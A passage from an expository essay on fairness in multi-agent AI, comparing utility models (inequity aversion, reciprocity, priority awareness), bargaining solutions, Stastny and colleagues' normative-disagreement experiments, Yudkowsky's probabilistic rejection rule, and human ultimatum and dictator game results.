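where k is the strength of the concern and 1/n is an equal share. If every payoff is 0, we count the outcome as equal. With two players and 10 units, a dictator keeps 5 + 50/k, or everything if k is 10 or less. With k = 25 it keeps 7, and as a responder it rejects offers below about 2.1. In the prisoner's dilemma it returns cooperation if k is at least 8, and it defects against a defector.

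With three or more agents, comparing one's share with the average differs from comparing it with each other agent's share. If A gets 4 of 12 units, it is at the average whether the others get 4 and 4 or 8 and 0. A relative-share agent is indifferent between these outcomes, whereas an inequity-averse agent loses 2α + 2β in the second. Fehr and Schmidt object that a relative-share agent that has fallen below the average in a public goods game would be as willing to punish another contributor as the free rider. They also point out that small departures from equality barely reduce its utility, so it never gives exactly half as a dictator. When players can choose any level of contribution, the same property makes complete free riding the only equilibrium. Cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma above because players there can only cooperate or defect, with nothing in between.

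**The total and the worst-off.** Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), put several theories into one two-player formula. An agent's utility is

- (1 − ρ)x + ρy when it is ahead, and
- (1 − σ)x + σy when it is behind.

If the other player has misbehaved, both ρ and σ fall by an amount θ. Setting ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0 gives the Fehr-Schmidt function. Charness and Rabin favour what they call social-welfare preferences, in which both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. An agent with these preferences wants everyone to have more, especially whoever has least.

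An agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.25 gives half in the dictator game and cooperates with a cooperator, as an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.6 would. It also cooperates with a defector, because it values cooperating at 1.25 and defecting at 1. In the ultimatum game it accepts any offer, since it prefers 1 unit for itself and 9 for the proposer to nothing for either. Charness and Rabin concede that only the term for misbehaviour can explain rejections. With θ = 0.75, an insulted responder's σ drops to −0.5, and it rejects offers below 2.5.

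For any number of players, we can write the same concern as

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ · smallest payoff + (1 − δ) · total],

where λ is the weight on the group and δ divides that weight between the worst-off player and the total. When the total is fixed, only the concern for the worst-off can lead to sharing. Two agents with λ = 0.8, one with δ = 0 and one with δ = 0.5, both return cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. As dictators, the first keeps all 10 units and the second gives away 5.

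**Reciprocity.** In the model that Matthew Rabin published in 1993, people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. A simplified version is

U = x + c · K · y,

where c is the strength of reciprocity and K is the other player's kindness. We can measure K as what the other player gives the agent minus the midpoint of what it could have given. An offer of 3 out of 10 then has K = 3 − 5 = −2.

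With c = 0.5, a responder values accepting that offer at 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 7 = −4, so it rejects it. It accepts only offers above about 3.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates, expecting the agent to cooperate too, gives the agent 3 when that player could have given 0, so K is 1.5. The agent then values cooperating at 5.25 and defecting at 5, so it cooperates. If the other player defects, K is negative and the agent defects in return. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as they are under inequity aversion. But as a dictator, this agent keeps everything, because the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind.

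To judge how kind or hostile a defection was, an agent needs a belief about what the defector expected it to do. Fehr and Schmidt note that this makes Rabin's model hard to apply and confines it to two players who move simultaneously. When players move in turn, the model can have an equilibrium in which the second cooperates whatever the first does. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's later model avoids that problem and also separates selfishness from reluctance to come out behind. As Charness and Rabin describe it, a player resents another's refusal to share equally more than a refusal to accept the smaller share. An offer of 2 is thus less offensive if the proposer's only alternative was to offer 8 than if it was to split equally.

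**Priority awareness.** The models so far treat the players as having equal claims. de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008), add a priority p for each agent, which may stand for need, wealth or the urgency of a task. They replace the payoff x with a perceived payoff

v · x/p + (1 − v) · x,

where v, between 0 and 1, is how much the priority counts, and they put the perceived payoffs into the Fehr-Schmidt function. With v = 1 and priorities of 1 for A and 2 for B, the agents perceive a split of 3.33 and 6.67 as equal. If A is the dictator, it gives B 6.67 units when β is above 2/3 and otherwise nothing. An ordinary inequity-averse dictator never gives more than half, though many respondents in de Jong and colleagues' survey said they would offer more than half to a much poorer player.

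One of their examples is a robot that fetches goods from two points, A and B, which are 2 units apart. Moving the robot closer to A benefits customers waiting for goods from A and harms those waiting for goods from B by the same amount, so its position divides a fixed sum. Under inequity aversion, the robot stands in the middle. If 60 percent of requests are for goods from A, it minimises the average wait by standing at A. Under priority awareness with v = 1, it stands 0.6 units from A, so that the payoffs are in the ratio 60 to 40.

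The same adjustment can destroy cooperation in a social dilemma. Suppose B has priority 2 and A has priority 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, again with v = 1. If both cooperate, B perceives 1.5 for itself and 3 for A, so its utility is 1.5(1 − α). If B defects against a cooperator, it perceives 2.5 and 0, so its utility is 2.5(1 − β). Since α is at least β and β is below 1, B always does better by defecting against a cooperator. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, which now looks unfair to B, and the agents have no way to cooperate at a 1:2 ratio. Fehr and Schmidt expect a similar problem in public goods games where the good is worth much more to some players than to others.

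| Model | Dictator with 10 units | Responder | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Gives 5 if β > 1/2, otherwise 0 | Rejects offers below 10α/(1 + 2α) | Returns cooperation if β ≥ 0.4; defects against a defector |
| Relative share | Keeps 5 + 50/k, or everything if k ≤ 10 | Rejects low offers | Returns cooperation if k ≥ 8; defects against a defector |
| Total and worst-off (θ = 0) | Gives 5 if ρ > 1/2, otherwise 0 | Accepts every offer | Returns cooperation if ρ ≥ 0.4; cooperates with a defector if σ ≥ 0.2 |
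| Reciprocity (simplified) | Gives 0 | Rejects low offers made by choice | Returns cooperation if c ≥ 0.44; defects against a defector |
| Priority awareness | Gives the share that priorities call for, or 0 | Rejects offers that are low given the priorities | May be unable to cooperate if priorities differ |

### All-or-nothing splits

The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts that a dictator gives either 5 units or none, but real dictators often give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that this refutes the prediction. They attribute the error to the model's linear penalty for having more than the other player, which they chose for simplicity, and suggest a penalty that grows faster as the gap widens.

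If the penalty for being ahead is g(x − y)², with g = 1/16, the dictator keeps 7 units and gives 3, because keeping more would increase the penalty by more than it increased the payoff. Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, get intermediate splits in a different way. Each agent has a fairness threshold and perceives payoffs through an S-shaped curve, so falling short of the threshold lowers perceived value more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it. The less the proposer identifies with the other agent, the more it keeps. But a responder whose threshold is half the resource rejects any offer below half, however closely it identifies with the proposer. Two agents with that threshold would therefore fail to agree whenever the proposer wanted more than half.

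Non-linear terms make it even harder to carry a result from one game to the other. When the total is 10, the squared penalty with g = 1/16 is the same function as the relative-share penalty with k = 25, so no experiment with splits of 10 units could tell the two agents apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent with the squared penalty values exploiting a cooperator at 5 − 25/16, or about 3.44, and defects, while the agent with the relative-share penalty values it at 5 − 25/4 = −1.25 and cooperates. They differ because a lone defector gets 5 out of a total of 5, which is a moderate gap in units but the largest possible gap in shares. Varying the size of the sum or testing both kinds of game would distinguish the two models.

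### Outcomes and intentions

Inequity aversion, relative share and priority awareness all depend only on an outcome's payoffs. A responder with α = 1 therefore rejects an offer of 2 whether a proposer chose it or a die roll determined it. But people care whether an offer was deliberate, and Fehr and Schmidt themselves cite an experiment in which responders demanded more when a proposer chose the offer than when a random device generated it.

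They reply that α and β need not represent a dislike of inequality as such. People usually judge intentions by how equal the results are, so someone who wants to punish a hostile offer behaves as if they disliked being behind. If so, the parameters summarise both the dislike of inequality and the wish to punish, and should stay constant as long as the offers are deliberate. This is a reasonable defence of the function as a description of deliberate offers, but it gives up the claim that α is a fixed trait. If a designer copies α from human bargaining into an agent that also receives randomly assigned shares, the agent will reject some shares that people would accept.

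Charness and Rabin raise a related problem with the evidence for inequity aversion. In the usual games, a player can lower another's payoff only when it has something to retaliate for, and doing so nearly always reduces inequality too, so either motive could explain a rejected offer. Similarly, returning cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma both avoids inequality and raises the total payoff. Inequity aversion may therefore fit these games well because players have few other ways to depart from self-interest.

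### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

All of these functions except pure self-interest compare or combine the payoffs of different agents. In a laboratory, both players receive money, so their payoffs are at least in the same units. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues' agents all earn the same reward for an apple and can observe a running measure of one another's rewards. Two AI agents from different developers may have neither a shared unit of reward nor a way to observe each other's rewards.

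A reward function has no natural unit, so doubling every reward doesn't change how a selfish agent ranks its options. But the scale matters to an inequity-averse agent, because it compares its reward with others'. Suppose A gets 1 point of reward per unit of computing time, and B's developer has set B's reward at 2 points per unit. If they split 10 units equally, A gets 5 points and B gets 10, and an inequity-averse A's utility falls because its reward is lower. Equal rewards would require giving about 6.67 units to A and 3.33 to B.

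The change of scale also lowers the threshold for sharing. If A is the dictator and keeps x units, its lead is x − 2(10 − x), so it shares once β exceeds 1/3 instead of 1/2. The agent with β = 0.45, which kept everything before, now gives B 3.33 units, though neither the resource nor A's preferences have changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, doubling B's rewards has the same effect on A as giving A twice B's priority, so A stops returning cooperation.

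A designer can avoid the problem by comparing physical quantities, such as units of computing time, instead of rewards. This works when the agents divide a single resource that each can use equally well. When there are several resources, or the agents have different needs, equal quantities may be worth very different amounts.

Another remedy is to rescale each agent's reward so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. In the example, this restores the 5/5 split. It would also produce that split if B's developer had set the higher reward because B's work was twice as valuable, so using it means assuming that every agent's best outcome matters equally. De Jong and colleagues' priorities are also a rescaling, but with them someone states openly how much each agent's claim should count.

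The agents must then learn one another's payoffs and priorities. De Jong and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods could let agents calculate their utilities without revealing these values to each other. Such methods don't show that a stated priority is accurate, and de Jong and colleagues assume that all of them are. A selfish agent could easily gain by overstating its priority. If A has priority 1 and B raises its stated priority from 2 to 4, B's share in the split that counts as equal rises from 6.67 units to 8.

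## Competing standards of a fair split, and agents that disagree about them

A stated priority changes which split counts as equal, so two agents can both want a fair division and still disagree about what it is. There is little room for such disagreement in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff, and its payoffs have the largest sum, product and minimum of the four outcomes. People with very different ideas of fairness can therefore all recommend it.

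Dividing a fixed sum between two identical agents is almost as easy. If A and B value computing time in the same way, have equal claims to it and get nothing unless they agree, it is hard to argue for anything but a 5/5 split. Stastny and colleagues make a similar point using *welfare functions*, which score each outcome for the whole group. A welfare function is *impartial* if its scores stay the same when the players swap places. In the Bach or Stravinsky game above, where an agreement gives the players 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, they consider a coin toss the solution under every impartial welfare function. Disagreement becomes likely when the agents differ in how they value the resource, what they can claim or what they would get without an agreement.

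### One sum, several fair splits

Suppose A and B divide 100 units of money and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility equals the number of units A gets. B's utility is the square root of the number B gets, so B would get a utility of 10 from all 100 units and 5 from just the first 25.

*Equal shares* means 50 units each, whatever the money is worth to either agent. *Envy-freeness* requires that each agent like its own share at least as much as the other's. When both want more of a single good, only a 50/50 split is envy-free. With several goods, other splits can be too. The processor and memory from above are worth 8 and 2 to A, and 3 and 7 to B. If both goods can be divided and A gets the whole processor and B all the memory, neither envies the other, even if B then gives A up to two-sevenths of the memory.

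The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If A gets x units, the product is x · √(100 − x), which is largest when A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. At that split, moving one unit between the agents changes each agent's utility by the same proportion, about 1.5 percent. Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets all four of these conditions: it is Pareto efficient, it treats identical agents identically, it does not depend on the units used to measure utility, and it stays the same when the agents lose an option they would not have chosen.

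The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the last of these conditions. Under the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, each agent gets the same fraction of its maximum possible utility. Here, the maximum is 100 for A and 10 for B. If A gets 61.8 units and B gets 38.2, their utilities are 61.8 and 6.18, so each gets 61.8 percent of its maximum.

Under the *utilitarian sum*, the best split is the one with the largest total utility. B's first quarter of a unit raises its utility by 0.5. Beyond that point, money adds more to A's utility than to B's, so A gets the other 99.75 units. A designer who wanted equal utilities would give A only 9.5 units, because B needs 90.5 to reach the same utility.

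| Standard | A / B | A / B if B's utilities are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Envy-freeness | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Nash | 66.7 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 / 38.2 | 61.8 / 38.2 |
| Utilitarian sum | 99.75 / 0.25 | 75 / 25 |
| Equal utilities | 9.5 / 90.5 | 61.8 / 38.2 |

The last column shows that only the utilitarian sum and equal utilities depend on the scale of utility. If we multiply B's utilities by 20 instead of 10, maximizing the utilitarian sum gives B everything. Rescaling both agents' utilities to run from 0 to 1, the remedy described earlier, has the same effect here as multiplying B's by 10. The standards still give different splits after this rescaling, with A's share at 50, 61.8, 66.7 or 75.

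The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions respond differently to losing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen. Suppose a regulation now stops A from taking more than 70 units. The Nash solution still gives A 66.7 units, because that split is still allowed. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the most A could get falls from 100 to 70, which reduces A's share to 49.7. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether we think a share should reflect what an agent could have had.

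Both solutions also give B less than half because extra money means less to it. One can dispute whether this is fair, since an agent whose utility flattens out quickly is easy to satisfy but may have done nothing to deserve a smaller share. B can also gain by lying. If it claims to value money linearly, as A does, both solutions split the money 50/50, which gives B 16.7 more units under Nash and 11.8 more under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

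The standards can give different splits because of the disagreement point, even when both agents value the resource linearly. In the earlier example, A and B divide 10 units of computing time, and A has a slow machine worth 3 units. Equal shares would still be 5/5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give A 6.5 and B 3.5, so that each gains 3.5 over what it would have had alone. If A's machine were worth 6 units, A would refuse 5/5, and the Nash solution would be 8/2. A defender of equal shares can object that A's luck in owning a machine should not affect how the shared time is divided, but would then have to accept that A may refuse the split.

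### Splits that start from claims

Agents often have unequal claims to a resource for reasons unrelated to utility. Suppose A has reserved 100 units of computing time and B has reserved 50, but the machine has only 100 available.

*Proportional shares* gives each agent the same fraction of its claim, here two-thirds, so A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3. *Constrained equal awards* gives both agents the same amount, except that neither gets more than it claimed, so each gets 50. *Constrained equal losses* divides the shortfall equally. The claims exceed the supply by 50 units, so each agent gets 25 less than it claimed, which leaves A with 75 and B with 25.

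The *contested-garment rule* comes from the Talmud, where two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. Each person concedes whatever they don't claim, and they split the rest equally. If A claims all 100 units and B claims 50, B concedes 50 to A and A concedes nothing. They split the remaining 50 equally, so A gets 75 and B gets 25.

In this case the result is the same as under equal losses, but the two rules come apart when there is less to divide:

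| Rule (claims of 100 and 50) | 40 units | 100 units | 130 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 26.7 / 13.3 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 86.7 / 43.3 |
| Constrained equal awards | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 40 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 40 |
| Contested garment | 20 / 20 | 75 / 25 | 90 / 40 |

With only 40 units, each agent claims more than the whole supply. Neither concedes anything under the contested-garment rule, so each gets 20 units even though A claims more. Under equal losses, B gets nothing because A's claim exceeds B's by more than 40 units.

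These rules also differ in how much an agent can gain by inflating its claim. If B claims all 100 units instead of 50, it gets 50 units under all four rules. That is a gain of 25 units under the contested-garment rule and equal losses, 16.7 under proportional shares, and none under equal awards.

The split of 66.7 and 33.3 is both the Nash solution when B's utility is the square root of its share and the proportional split when A's claim is twice B's. The two calculations are closely related, because maximising x · √(100 − x) gives the same answer as maximising x² · (100 − x), in which A's share counts double. So a researcher who sees an agent propose 66.7/33.3 can't tell from the numbers whether it was responding to the other agent's needs or to its claims.

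### When agents trained on different standards meet

Two companies might separately train negotiating agents, each using a standard that its own staff consider fair, and the agents would first meet in deployment. Stastny and colleagues call the resulting conflict *normative disagreement*. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. Bach gives the largest sum, Stravinsky gives the largest minimum, and tossing a coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. The players are bargaining, but not over a fixed sum, because the total is 5 under Bach and 4 under Stravinsky, and maximising the sum favours the player who gets 4.

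Impartiality rules out some agreements. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11). But swapping the players' places turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10), so no reasonable impartial standard supports (1, 11). The remaining disagreements are between standards that are each based on a principle.

The researchers trained agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which each agent earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. The other two were a repeated version of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and the coin game described earlier, in which the joint coins benefit one agent more than the other.

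They used two learning methods. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. The second is a version of tit-for-tat for complex games. The designer chooses a welfare function, and training produces a cooperative policy that maximises it and a punishment policy that minimises the other agent's reward. The agent plays the cooperative policy until it detects a deviation, then punishes for a while. Some of these agents maximised the sum of rewards, and others maximised that sum minus a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent rewards.

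After training, the researchers paired agents from separate runs. They scored each pair from 0 (failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best outcome under whichever welfare function rated the pair's behaviour highest), so a pair could score 1 by settling on either standard. In the two social dilemmas, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when both agents had learned the same standard and sharply when they had learned different ones.

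In the bargaining coin game, tit-for-tat agents with different standards don't always clash. Two agents that maximised the sum scored 0.82 together, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 in the other. This may be because one agent benefits more from the joint coins. If that agent cares only about the sum and its disadvantaged partner expects compensation, each holds the standard that favours itself and their demands conflict. If the roles are reversed, each holds the standard that favours the other, so their demands don't conflict. If this is right, the damage comes from self-serving disagreement, which is probably also the more common kind, since a company has little reason to train its agent on a standard under which it loses.

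When a tit-for-tat agent saw its partner collect a coin as compensation, it treated this as defection and punished it. In Bach or Stravinsky, however, it did not treat the mismatch as defection and had no other way to respond, so it kept choosing its own composer. LOLA agents also failed in this game. Different training runs settled on different composers, so agents can acquire incompatible conventions even if nobody has given them a standard.

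The average scores make the comparison look clearer than it is. The researchers discarded some Bach or Stravinsky runs in which agents trained on the sum of rewards learned the more equal outcome instead. In the bargaining coin game, nearly all LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and the researchers labelled some as utilitarian based on small differences. All the agents also knew each other's rewards in full, which agents from competing companies probably would not.

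As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. They gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another standard. If it does, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the sum-maximising agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.91, and making the other agent norm-adaptive raised it to 0.69. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

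But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If it accepts both standards and meets an agent that accepts only one, they use that one. The developers therefore face a bargaining problem too, because each wants its own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible, but two stubborn agents do badly together.

The researchers also prove a limit on what any design can achieve. Suppose each agent's policy is an equilibrium with its own kind, so that nobody can gain by deviating from it. When agents with different standards meet, neither can get more than the other's standard would give it. If A considers 6/4 fair and B considers 5/5 fair, A gets at most 5 and B at most 4, so at least one unit of the 10 is wasted. If each treats the other's behaviour as a violation and punishes it permanently, both can end up with far less, little more than the worst outcome the other can impose.

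### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, proposed a way to limit this waste in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept less than its fair share, by its own standard, only if the other agent also gets less than its fair share by that same standard. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each agent 12 and full defection gives each 8. Suppose you consider 12 each fair, and the other agent claims that 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair. You should refuse, because otherwise everyone you meet has a reason to adopt a skewed standard. But you can accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent. It gets less than the 12 your standard would have given it, so it has gained nothing by insisting on its own, and you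 both do better than 8. Each agent can prepare a list of such concessions, each worse for both than the last, and they settle where the lists meet.

In the ultimatum game the responder can't throw away part of the money, so it uses probability instead. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, gives the rule for a responder who thinks 5 out of 10 is fair. It always accepts 5 or more. If the offer q is lower, it accepts with probability

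p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, a proposer that keeps 10 − q would get 5 on average whatever it offered. The exponent makes low offers earn slightly less. A proposer that asks for 6 units gets them just under five times in six, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 5.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
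| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

A selfish proposer who knows the rule offers 5, so nothing is wasted. Waste occurs when both agents are sincere but disagree about what is fair. If the proposer believes that 6/4 is fair and offers 4, the responder sometimes refuses, and the two lose about 1.7 of the 10 units on average. The proposer gets about 1 unit less than it thought fair, and the responder gets about 0.7 of a unit less than if it always accepted. The waste is smaller when the disagreement is smaller. If the proposer thinks its fair share is 5 + d, the expected waste is close to 10d/(5 + d), which is roughly 2d when d is small. A responder who rejected everything below 5 would deter greedy proposers just as well, but the two would lose all 10 units if a sincere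 proposer offered 4.99.

The waste of 1.7 units is more than the one unit that must be wasted under Stastny and colleagues' limit. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter named Stuart suggested giving each agent the share that the other considers fair for it. With standards of 6/4 and 5/5, A would get 5 and B would get 4. This would waste only the unavoidable one unit, provided that the agents can discard it.

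But under this scheme an agent's own payoff doesn't depend on what it thinks the other deserves, so it could lower the other's share out of spite, by mistake or as a threat without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent loses at least a little with every step away from the other's standard. Another commenter suggested that the extra punishment is useful mainly when agents can't fully trust each other, and that agents who could read each other's code might reduce it almost to nothing. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can be Pareto efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions. B's gain from hiding its square-root utility is an example. Removing the incentive to lie therefore requires some waste. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the idea to games with any number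 of players, each with its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

One objection is that the penalty is too gentle to deter low offers. A proposer who offers 2 instead of 5 loses only about 0.02 units on average, so the low offer becomes profitable if one responder in a hundred accepts everything. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and replies that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gains from exploiting such responders. The steeper penalty adds little waste. If a tenth of all responders accept anything, the others need to accept an offer of 4 slightly less than 81 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, and a sincere 6/4 pair then wastes about 1.9 units instead of 1.7. To set the penalty, the responder needs to know roughly how common responders who accept anything are.

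**Inflated standards.** The rule works equally well for a responder that thinks 7 of the 10 units are rightfully its own. It would accept lower offers just often enough to leave the proposer slightly under 3 on average, so a selfish proposer that knew this would offer 7. The proposer can protect itself with a matching rule. If it considers 5/5 fair, it can offer 7 slightly less than five times in seven and nothing otherwise, which holds the responder to just under 5 on average. The proposer loses almost nothing by doing this, because the responder's rule leaves it with about 3 units whatever it offers. But a purely selfish proposer has no reason to do it, so responders stop gaining from inflated standards only if enough proposers resist them.

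*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that a fair policy of this kind prevents conflict only if other agents also adopt it or choose their own policy as a best response to it. An agent with a fair policy refuses to let the other's demands determine that policy, since that would make it exploitable. But the other agent may reason the same way and commit to demanding 8 units before it learns anything about the responder. The responder's policy then can't change the offer, so the responder gets 1.24 units on average instead of the 2 it could have had by accepting.

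The essay argues that the best way of bargaining depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Agents with different histories or expectations may therefore settle on different methods, contrary to the usual reply that capable agents will converge on the best one. The essay also argues that an agent might refuse to use Yudkowsky's lists of concessions, because agreeing to the procedure would assure the other side that the worst conflict won't happen and so encourage it to ask for more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved in a negotiation that never took place.

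The rule also requires a responder to be willing to carry out its rejections. A selfish responder is not, so the rule is not part of any subgame perfect equilibrium between selfish players. Yudkowsky relies on agents that can predict each other's decision procedures, for example by reading each other's code. An agent could also bind itself in advance by ordinary means. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee of a financial technology company describes telling their boss before a performance review that they would certainly stay after the top rating, with 90 percent probability after an average one, and with 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had declined an offer to make the random draw verifiable. Two programs with no reason to trust each other would need to verify the draw,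 because a responder that can choose its "random" result will always accept.

### Fairness as a preference and as a convention

The utility functions in the previous section treat fairness as a preference, but a convention can produce the same split between agents that care only about themselves. In the Nash demand game, a selfish agent demands half if it expects everyone else to demand half. The game has many equilibria, and the standard of fairness selects one of them, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

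In his theory of justice, the economist Ken Binmore set out to defend a version of the philosopher John Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for agents constrained only by rational self-interest. But self-interest supports unequal conventions just as well. If everyone expects the agent that arrived first to get 7 units and the other 3, neither gains by deviating. A convention's stability therefore doesn't show that it is fair, and a defender of equality has to explain why agents would settle on an equal convention.

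The two accounts make different predictions when bargaining power disappears. For selfish players, the dictator game and a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each have only one equilibrium, so there is no choice between equilibria for a convention to settle. If an agent still shares in the first game or cooperates in the second, with nothing to fear and no future rounds, it must either prefer to do so or be following its rule blindly.

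Self-interested and inequity-averse agents also respond differently to a counterpart that follows another convention. Suppose the agent knows that its counterpart will demand 7 of the 10 units. An agent that follows a convention out of self-interest demands 3, because 3 is better than nothing. An inequity-averse agent with α = 1 values that outcome at −1, so it prefers no deal, which it values at 0. Giving agents a preference for fairness can thus prevent a deal when standards clash, whereas selfish agents can adapt once they know what the counterpart will demand.

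Preferences and conventions can also work together. If both agents have α = 1, neither accepts less than 3.33 units, so the possible agreements in the demand game narrow from the whole range to splits between 3.33/6.67 and 6.67/3.33. The agents still need a convention to choose among these splits and avoid incompatible demands.

A refusal can look the same to an observer whichever account is true. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* models an ultimatum game with two kinds of responder, which it calls Kantian and Hobbesian. Kantians sincerely reject insulting offers, which gets them a larger share. Hobbesians care only about the money, and they can get the same treatment only if there are enough Kantians. A proposer may then make a fair offer to a selfish responder because it can't rule out that the responder would sincerely reject an insulting one. If a developer publishes a selfish agent's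 reward function, that uncertainty disappears, and the agent loses the benefit unless it can bind itself to a rule such as Yudkowsky's.

A commenter on the online essay *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* was unsure whether a designer should build fairness into an agent's utility function. Random rejection works well between agents that can refuse each other's offers. But if Alice alone decides and Bob can't punish her, fairness presumably still matters, which suggests that it belongs in her utility function. The commenter worries that Alice would then have to consider the interests of strangers in everything she does, even when they have no part in the division.

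## Experiments with people

A designer who builds fairness into an agent's utility function has to choose parameter values, and most of the available values come from experiments with people. Fehr and Schmidt, for example, based their values for α on the offers that responders rejected in ultimatum experiments. Results from experiments with people also matter for language models, because these models learn from text people wrote.

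### Ultimatum offers and dictator gifts

In the first ultimatum experiments, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered more than the tiny amounts that theory predicted. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, in which proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and half of them offered an equal split. Responders typically reject offers below 20 percent, according to *Know your neighbor*, a 2018 study of how social context affects fairness.

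The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice describes two early ultimatum game experiments in which people split 10 dollars. In Robert Forsythe's, no proposer tried to keep everything, and 75 percent offered at least half. In Daniel Kahneman's, the average offer was 4.76 dollars, and the lowest offer that responders would accept averaged 2.59 dollars. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder who accepts no less than 2.59 dollars has an α of about 0.54.

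Dictators give less than proposers in the ultimatum game. Forsythe also ran a dictator game with 10 dollars, in which 21 percent gave nothing and 21 percent gave half. The other 58 percent gave amounts that the linear Fehr-Schmidt function doesn't allow, since it predicts gifts of either nothing or half. The average gift was 28.35 percent of the sum in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis and 29.65 percent in another from 2022. An earlier review had estimated 15 to 20 percent.

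The ultimatum game differs from the dictator game only in that the responder can reject the offer. If proposers offer 40 percent and dictators give 28 percent, fear of rejection seems to account for about 12 percentage points of the offer, and concern for the other player for the rest. This subtraction is crude, because fear alone might have been enough to produce the whole offer. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, a selfish proposer who knew how often responders rejected each offer would have earned the most by offering exactly half. An even split in an ultimatum game is therefore weak evidence that the proposer cares about fairness.

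Proposers also offer less when they expect a low offer to be accepted. Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan told some proposers that the responder would not know how much money there was to divide. These proposers offered an average of 3.14 dollars out of 10, compared with 4.05 among proposers who faced informed responders. In a similar experiment by Madan Pillutla and Murnighan, proposers facing uninformed responders offered 3.54 dollars on average. The average fell to 2.61 when the offers carried the label "this is fair" and rose to 4.67 when an independent third party judged whether the offers were fair.

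Dictators seem to care less than proposers in the ultimatum game about what the other player knows. Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt found no significant difference between dictators whose recipients knew the total and those whose recipients did not. They concluded that dictators are truly concerned with fairness, while proposers only appear to be. But dictators do respond to other details of the situation.

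### What changes a dictator's gift

In an experiment John List published in 2007, both players started with 5 dollars and the dictator received another 5. In the baseline condition, dictators could give away any part of the extra 5 dollars. In other conditions they could also take money from the recipient, and in one of these they had earned their money in a 30-minute task.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average gift |
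|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

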